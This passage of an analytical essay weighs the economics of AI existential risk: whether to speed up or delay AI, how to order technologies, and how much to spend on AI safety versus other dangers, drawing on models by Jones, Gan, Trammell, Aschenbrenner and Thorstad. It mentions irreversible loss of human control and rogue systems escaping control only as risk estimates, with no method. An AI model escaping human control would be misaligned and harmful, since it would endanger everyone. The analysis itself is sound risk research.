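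Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the problem for AI itself. Each month that people use a model of a given ability carries some risk, and so does each advance to a stronger model. Slowing down lengthens the exposure at each level and does not by itself make any advance safer. So the argument for speed has some force within AI development, and extra time is worth having only if safety researchers use it well.

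In Gan's scenario, which relies on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, the chance of an irreversible loss of human control is 75%. Gan then considers a laboratory that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the original development path. Computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can spend much of the difference on more safety research.

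One version of this plan reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to meet its limits on monthly risk and delay. Customers lose about 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the 8% is what a delay could achieve under the stated assumptions. If safety research achieves nothing, the delay only adds exposure to risk.

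Whether to accelerate also depends on the period considered. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of the 2019 draft of Aschenbrenner's paper, a reader asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when people worried about AI usually think in terms of 20 to 100. The reader noted that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years. A society can accept that higher risk if it will survive to enjoy the safer centuries afterwards, but the time available to make AI safe may be much shorter than the time growing wealth takes to change people's priorities.

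Another reader, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, doubted that accelerating still makes sense if the hazard curve's peak is very high, as it might be with AI. In the model without transition risk, a high peak is a reason to cross it faster. The objection succeeds if people can lower the peak by spending more on safety before they reach it, as the reader also suggested.

The assumption about policy is also harder to accept for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner weighs safety against consumption for everyone, whereas AI companies and governments compete. A company that expects a rival to launch first may cut its safety work however rich its customers are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy can weaken or reverse the benefit of acceleration, but argue that the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. Competition over AI might well cause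 a severe enough failure, and because the technology could be decisive within a few years, the failure wouldn't have to last long.

### Growth against extinction

Besides protecting people from other dangers, advanced AI might make them much richer, which would be another reason to want it soon. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk that wealth would justify. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of ending humanity. With logarithmic utility, people should use it for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should stop at once.

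The answer also depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility corresponds to γ = 1, and a higher γ means a quicker decline. With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, people should use AI for only four and a half years, becoming 57% richer at a total risk of 4%.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% yearly chance of dying. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking for different benefits.

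| Benefit of AI | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, mortality halved | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, mortality halved | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because the benefit of consumption is capped. Longer lives justify more risk, because the gain is in years of life, the same units as the loss from extinction, and it doesn't shrink as people get richer. Halving mortality raises the tolerable risk about sixfold for γ = 2 with 10% growth, and about fourteenfold for γ = 3.

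Jones's model omits other existential dangers, but his equations can include them because they also shorten lives. If those dangers carry a risk of about 0.083% a year before AI and 0.01% after it, as in the illustration, and AI brings 10% growth but no medical benefit, including them raises the tolerable AI risk for γ = 2 from 4.9% to about 8.4%. An AI-caused risk of 10% would still be too high. If AI also halved mortality, 10% would be well within the limit, so most of the case for accepting the risk depends on AI's medical benefits.

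Caring more about future generations can lower or raise the tolerable risk. With γ = 2, infinite consumption and much less discounting of the future, it falls to about 3% if AI doesn't change mortality but rises to 91% if AI halves mortality. It rises because every future generation would live longer. The 91% figure also assumes that, without AI now, no future generation would ever get those longer lives.

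That comparison is between using AI and never using it. With γ = 2, 10% growth and halved mortality, people should accept a risk of up to 29%. If the actual risk is 10%, using AI immediately is much better than never using it. But by Jones's equations, waiting one year is better still if the risk falls below about 9.5% in that time, so a government could be wrong to launch AI this year even though the risk is well below the 29% limit.

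Jones acknowledges that investment in safety might lower the risk, and that it may be best to wait until the risk can't be lowered further. *The AI Dilemma*, a post written for effective altruists, describes an extension of his model that includes the option to pause. The original calculations contained an error, and the corrected results from August 2025 show that pausing is best in some of the cases. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that a person weighing AI's benefits against its risks would sometimes prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

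### Meeting AI before the other dangers

Bostrom argues that superintelligence should come before synthetic biology and nanotechnology so that it can manage their dangers. This is a more specific reason to hurry, but it holds only if an earlier launch would change the order in which the technologies arrive.

Suppose another technology will carry a one-time 5% risk unless a superintelligence is there to manage it. A government can launch AI now, at an AI-caused risk of 10%, or in five years, when safety research will have reduced that risk to 6.1%. Suppose also that a successful launch removes the 5% risk completely and that there are no other dangers. If the other technology arrives within those five years, a delayed AI comes too late to help with its introduction, but if it arrives later, AI will be there in either case. Launching now is therefore safer only if the other technology is more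 than about 83% likely to arrive within the five years.

These numbers favour waiting because they assume that preparation greatly reduces AI-caused risk. If five more years of preparation would reduce that risk only from 10% to 9.5%, a chance of about 11% that the other technology arrives in that time would justify launching now. Deciding whether to hurry therefore requires an estimate of when the other technology will arrive, as well as how dangerous it is.

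AI also has to speed up relative to the other technologies. A general increase in research funding might bring them all forward and leave their order unchanged. AI progress could even make things worse if systems short of superintelligence help biologists build dangerous viruses before anyone has a system capable of stopping them. The order-of-arrival argument therefore calls for something quite different from the balanced acceleration that Trammell and Aschenbrenner analyse.

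*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an EA Forum post, quotes Sam Altman as saying that people must either make AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities across the board) turn out well or "wait for the asteroid to hit." Asteroids are almost no reason to hurry, since natural events make up only a tiny part of Ord's baseline, but a dangerous technology that may arrive within a few years is a much better reason. Bostrom's 2026 proposal to develop a capable system quickly and then pause before full deployment would keep some chance of getting AI before such a technology, while recovering some of the preparation time.

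### Advancing the protective uses first

A government can also change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up defences and slowing down the most dangerous work, a policy known as differential technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging the technologies for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that several years of such a policy could be quite valuable if transformative AI may come soon. It describes the policy as directing effort towards goals other than faster science, without trying to slow science down.

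Specialised systems could remove a large part of the danger without an early superintelligence, but probably not most of it. They can help against engineered pandemics, which account for somewhat under two-fifths of Ord's baseline. Most of the rest comes from unforeseen and other man-made dangers, and protecting against those would probably take a far more capable system that is also aligned.

Even partial success with narrow systems weakens the case for hurrying. If they cut the baseline risk from 8% to 5%, as in the earlier example, the highest AI-caused risk at which building superintelligence lowers the total drops from 7.1% to about 4.0%. Each year of earlier launch then avoids only about 0.04 percentage points of other risk instead of 0.07. The same applies to medicine. In Jones's model with γ = 2 and 10% growth, if specialised AI first achieves half of the fall in mortality, the extinction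 risk worth taking for the rest drops from 29% to about 18%.

The hard part is separating safe work from dangerous work. A model that understands viruses well enough to design a vaccine may also help someone design a virus, and companies often get better specialised tools by training more capable general models. Holding one technology back can also push people towards something worse. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of opposition to nuclear power, which led to more coal burning because demand for energy kept growing. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulating nuclear power probably slowed American growth, but that the following 45 years were hardly catastrophic. Both can be right, and a government that restrains frontier AI should ask what companies and armies would use instead.

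A recent proposal from the AI Futures Project tries to separate the use of existing models from the development of more capable ones by regulating how companies divide their computing power. As Gan describes it, a company would have to reserve a minimum share for customers and another for published safety research, for example 70% and 25%. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, compared with half in Gan's full-speed scenario. Customers could keep using existing models to develop drugs or detect outbreaks while capabilities advanced more slowly. They could also misuse those models, so the 70% is protective only if access rules prevent the most dangerous uses. The regulator would have to check how companies classify their computing, and a company could try to pass off capability research as safety research, since work that makes a model more reliable often also makes it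 more useful.

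## Deciding how much to spend on reducing each risk

A government has to divide its money between making AI safer and reducing other dangers, whatever it decides about the timing of AI. It should compare how much each measure would lower total risk in the world it expects. The net estimate doesn't show this, because it compares a world with AI to a world without it, and the government will spend the money in only one of them.

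### Making AI safer

Suppose companies will build advanced AI whatever the government does. In the illustration, total risk is then 10.9%. If safety researchers could remove AI-caused risk entirely, only the 1% residual risk would remain, so the total would fall by 9.9 percentage points. The fall is slightly less than 10 points because, of the 100 histories in 1,000 that AI would have ended, one would end in some other catastrophe instead. The reduction is p(1 − e), which doesn't include the baseline.

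The table compares three cases, all with a residual risk of 1%.

| AI-caused risk | Baseline risk | Net figure | Reduction from removing AI-caused risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | +2.9 points | 9.9 points |
| 40% | 37.6% | +3.0 points | 39.6 points |
| 5% | 8% | −2.05 points | 4.95 points |

The net figure is almost the same in the top two rows, but safety work could remove four times as much risk in the second row. In the bottom row, AI lowers total risk, but removing the risk it still causes would lower the total by more than twice as much as building AI did. A government might conclude from the net figure alone that AI is already safe enough.

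Partial reductions work the same way. Each percentage point taken off AI-caused risk lowers the total by 0.99 points, whatever the starting level. If a research programme instead removes a fixed fraction of AI-caused risk, such as a tenth, it lowers the total by about 4 points when that risk is 40% and by about half a point when it is 5%.

The baseline does matter if someone can still refuse to build AI. If AI-caused risk were 10%, a world government that builds AI only when this lowers total risk would refuse, and would face the 8% baseline. Research that cut AI-caused risk to 8% would not lower the risk the world faces, because total risk with AI would be 8.9%, above the baseline, and the government would still refuse. Removing AI-caused risk completely would lower total risk by 7 percentage points instead of 9.9. But no such government exists, and companies are building more capable systems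 now, so the calculation that ignores the baseline is the better guide to what safety research is worth.

### Reducing the other dangers

The value of work on pandemics or nuclear war depends much more on the plan for AI. Suppose a programme cuts every non-AI risk by a tenth. If nobody builds AI this century, the programme lowers the baseline risk from 8% to 7.2%, a reduction of 0.8 percentage points. If companies build AI now and it protects people as well as the illustration assumes, the programme lowers the residual risk from 1% to 0.9%. That reduction matters only in the 90% of cases where AI hasn't already caused an existential catastrophe, so the programme lowers total risk by about 0.09 points, roughly a ninth as much.

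Most of that difference comes from assuming a residual risk of 1%. The forecasts discussed earlier implied a risk closer to 5%, at which the same programme would save 0.45 points. The case for cutting biosecurity budgets because AI will soon greatly reduce pandemic risk depends on the 1% figure, which has the least evidence behind it.

Even if AI will protect people very well, it can't protect anyone from a virus released before AI exists. If AI arrives in ten years, the other dangers in the illustration carry a risk of about 0.83% before then and about 0.90% over the following ninety years, so almost half of the century's non-AI risk comes in the first ten years. Cutting the non-AI risk by a tenth throughout the century would then lower the total risk by about 0.15 percentage points, compared with about 0.4 if AI arrives in fifty years. Because so much of the risk comes before AI arrives,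 measures that work quickly have an advantage. Better ventilation in public buildings could help within a few years, while a vaccine programme that needs thirty might produce something AI could have designed by then anyway.

Reducing other dangers also makes it safer to delay AI. The best pause in the earlier example lasted about 26 years and left a total risk of 3.6%. If people halved the background hazard during the pause, the total would fall to about 2.5%. Waiting longer, until about year 35, would lower it further to 2.4%. Halving the same hazard would not lower the total if companies launched AI today.

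Reducing AI-caused risk and reducing other risks each make the other more valuable. If someone prevents a pandemic before AI arrives, the people saved must still survive AI's arrival. They have a 90% chance of surviving it if AI-caused risk is 10%, but only a 60% chance if it is 40%.

A funder usually doesn't know which plan the world will follow. If there is a 90% chance that companies build AI now and a 10% chance that nobody builds it this century, cutting non-AI risks by a tenth lowers total existential risk by about 0.16 percentage points on average, and half of that reduction comes from the case without AI. Cutting AI-caused risk by a tenth lowers the total by about 0.89 points. These figures don't show that AI safety is the better investment, because removing a tenth of one risk may cost far more than removing a tenth of another.

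McAleese recommends reducing all sources of existential risk as a "robustly positive" action, meaning one that helps whether AI comes early or late. The pandemic work in the illustration fits this description because it lowers total risk on every plan. But the reduction ranges from 0.09 to 0.8 points, so a funder still needs a view about AI to decide how much to give.

### Jones's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and tries to estimate how much of their income people should spend to make it less likely to kill them. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) compares this decision with one he studied earlier, whether to develop AI at all. He says only total risk matters when deciding whether to develop AI, since a person may die of cancer or of AI. For the spending decision, he uses the risk from AI alone.

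In the model, a typical person divides her income y between consumption and safety for several years. At the end of that time, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. She chooses the safety spending x that maximises:

u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) × βV

Here u is the wellbeing she gets from consumption, p(x) is the AI-caused risk that remains after she spends x, V is the wellbeing of the rest of her life if she survives, and β discounts it because it comes later. She should keep spending until another dollar would do her as much good if she consumed it. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this means:

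s/(1 − s) = responsiveness of the risk × size of the risk × value of life

Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries cautious values, a responsiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the responsiveness, the risk and this ratio gives the share of GDP that is worth spending, which is 1.8% even with these cautious values.

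In his full calculation, he assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. With these numbers, and no weight given to future generations, people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change to the assumptions | Best spending per year |
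|---|---|
| None | 15.8% of GDP |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes in twenty years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Spending falls if money becomes less effective at reducing a risk, but also if it becomes much more effective, because people can then remove most of the danger cheaply.

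Jones also varied several assumptions at once in 10 million simulations, with risks between 0% and 2%. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it. With his other assumptions unchanged, his equations imply that people should spend nothing on a risk below about 0.24%. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs with no spending fell to about 13%.

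The other existential dangers hardly affect these results. Jones says they could be included in the discount factor β, since they make people less likely to live to enjoy their later years. Adding the illustration's background hazard to his main case lowers optimal safety spending from 15.8% to roughly 15.6% of GDP. By contrast, if the risk from AI is 5%, optimal safety spending under his equations is about a third of GDP, even though AI with that level of risk makes the world safer overall in the illustration. Nobody knows whether so much money could be spent usefully, but the calculation confirms that a favourable net figure is no reason to neglect safety.

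Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, writes that 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year and that Jones thinks the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". *The Economics of p(doom)* goes further and finds that a planner who accepted a risk estimate as low as LeCun's would still pay at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid existential risk from AI. It calls the present underinvestment in safety colossal. But the 10% is the value of complete safety, which can't be bought, so it is an upper limit on sensible spending. Jones tries to model what the money would achieve.

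His model of that is still the weakest part of his estimate. He motivates it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. People knew that staying at home slowed the virus, and they could see cases fall. There is no comparable measurement of how much AI-caused risk a billion dollars removes. One commenter on the EA Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* observes that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse, and would be very concerned about what a sudden $100 billion a year would do.

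Safety spending could plausibly do harm. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work, however well-intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Jones's equations can't represent this, because they allow safety spending to have no effect but not to make AI more dangerous.

If spending does help, the first dollar in his main case is worth about four dollars to the people it protects, so he could have overestimated its effect about fourfold and it would still be worth spending. This margin for error supports raising budgets from their present low level and checking what the money achieves, but it is much weaker support for spending 15.8% of GDP.

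*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans. The objection is partly fair, because Jones chose 1% as a benchmark rather than deriving it from an argument about how such a system would behave. But 1% is cautious, since the survey of AI researchers he cites gives medians of 5% or 10%. His simulations also include risks close to zero, where the optimal spending is zero.

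### Whether later risk will be low

Jones's main estimate counts only people alive today. Many people who study existential risk also count future generations, and claim that reducing the risk is astronomically valuable because a catastrophe would prevent them from ever living. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this claim is hard to reconcile with high estimates of the risk.

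He starts with a model that he attributes to Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity can't expect to last long, so the whole future is worth only about four centuries like this one. If the risk is 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

In this model, halving the risk in this century alone is worth half a century, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. Cutting it from 20% to 10% raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by ten percentage points, but survivors can expect only about five centuries, including the present one. Cutting it from 2% to 1% raises the chance by one point, but survivors can expect about fifty centuries. No reduction in this century's risk can be worth more than one extra century, however high the risk was.

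More generous assumptions add little to the value of reducing risk while the risk stays high. Even a programme that cut a 20% risk by nine-tenths in every future century would be worth only 45 centuries like ours. If the value of each century instead grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 centuries like ours when the risk is 0.2%, but fewer than five when it is 20%.

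The time-of-perils hypothesis is the assumption that can support the claim of astronomical value. *Charting the precipice*, by Rethink Priorities, describes it as the view that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. Thorstad finds that the claim holds only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is extremely low. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries like the present one.

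| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, she should try hard to survive, because a long life may follow. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might as well enjoy the time she has.

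Thorstad then examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds none convincing. Humanity might grow wiser, but he thinks nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk by enough. Uniting all countries, for example, would at most make a government care about twenty times as many people as a large country's government does now. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as in Aschenbrenner's model of growth. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, when engineered viruses and rogue AI come from technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence or a deliberately spread virus could probably reach Mars.

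The 2022 working paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* called the hypothesis probably false. The later paper concludes only that the three arguments are inconclusive. It mentions in a footnote that AI might end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every risk, but sets this aside as too large a question for one paper.

That is the main argument for many people. In the comments on Harris's summary of the paper, one reader complained that Thorstad had left out the reason most believers accept the hypothesis. Another replied that he was right to, because a paper should be about one thing and the idea of an aligned AI that fixes everything forever was "severely unproven". The omission is reasonable in a paper that tests the other arguments, but it means the paper can't show the hypothesis is false.

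AI would easily satisfy Thorstad's condition that the danger be short, since many people expect superintelligence within decades. His condition that later risk be extremely low is much harder to meet. McAleese thinks an aligned superintelligence would meet it almost by definition. But Nielsen thinks the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence confers, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technology, and not whether a rogue system escapes control. If he is right, an AI could do exactly what its users want and still leave many people able to build terrible weapons.

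Suppose humanity builds AI now at an AI-caused risk of 10%, and the residual risk then stays the same in every later century. The table shows what removing the whole 10% would be worth if each century has the same value.

| Residual risk per century | Centuries humanity can expect after a safe launch | Value of removing the AI-caused risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 1.9 centuries |
| 1% | 99 | 9.9 centuries |
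| 0.01% | 9,999 | about 1,000 centuries |

In the illustration, AI cuts the other dangers to 1% a century, which is still far too high for safety work to be astronomically valuable. The remaining risk would have to be at least a hundred times lower and stay low for thousands of centuries, and no forecast covers a period nearly that long.

But a funder doesn't have to be confident that AI will make the future that safe. Even with a 10% chance that AI cuts the residual risk to 0.01% and a 90% chance that the risk stays at 5%, removing the AI-caused risk is worth about 100 centuries on average. Someone would have to be nearly certain that AI won't end the dangerous period to conclude that the work has only modest value, and Thorstad gives no argument for that certainty.

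He also accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, and says his argument does little to challenge such work. Jones's estimate is based on those benefits. The time-of-perils dispute therefore matters most when a funder compares AI safety with causes such as poverty relief, and much less when a government decides whether to spend its first billion on making AI less likely to kill its citizens.
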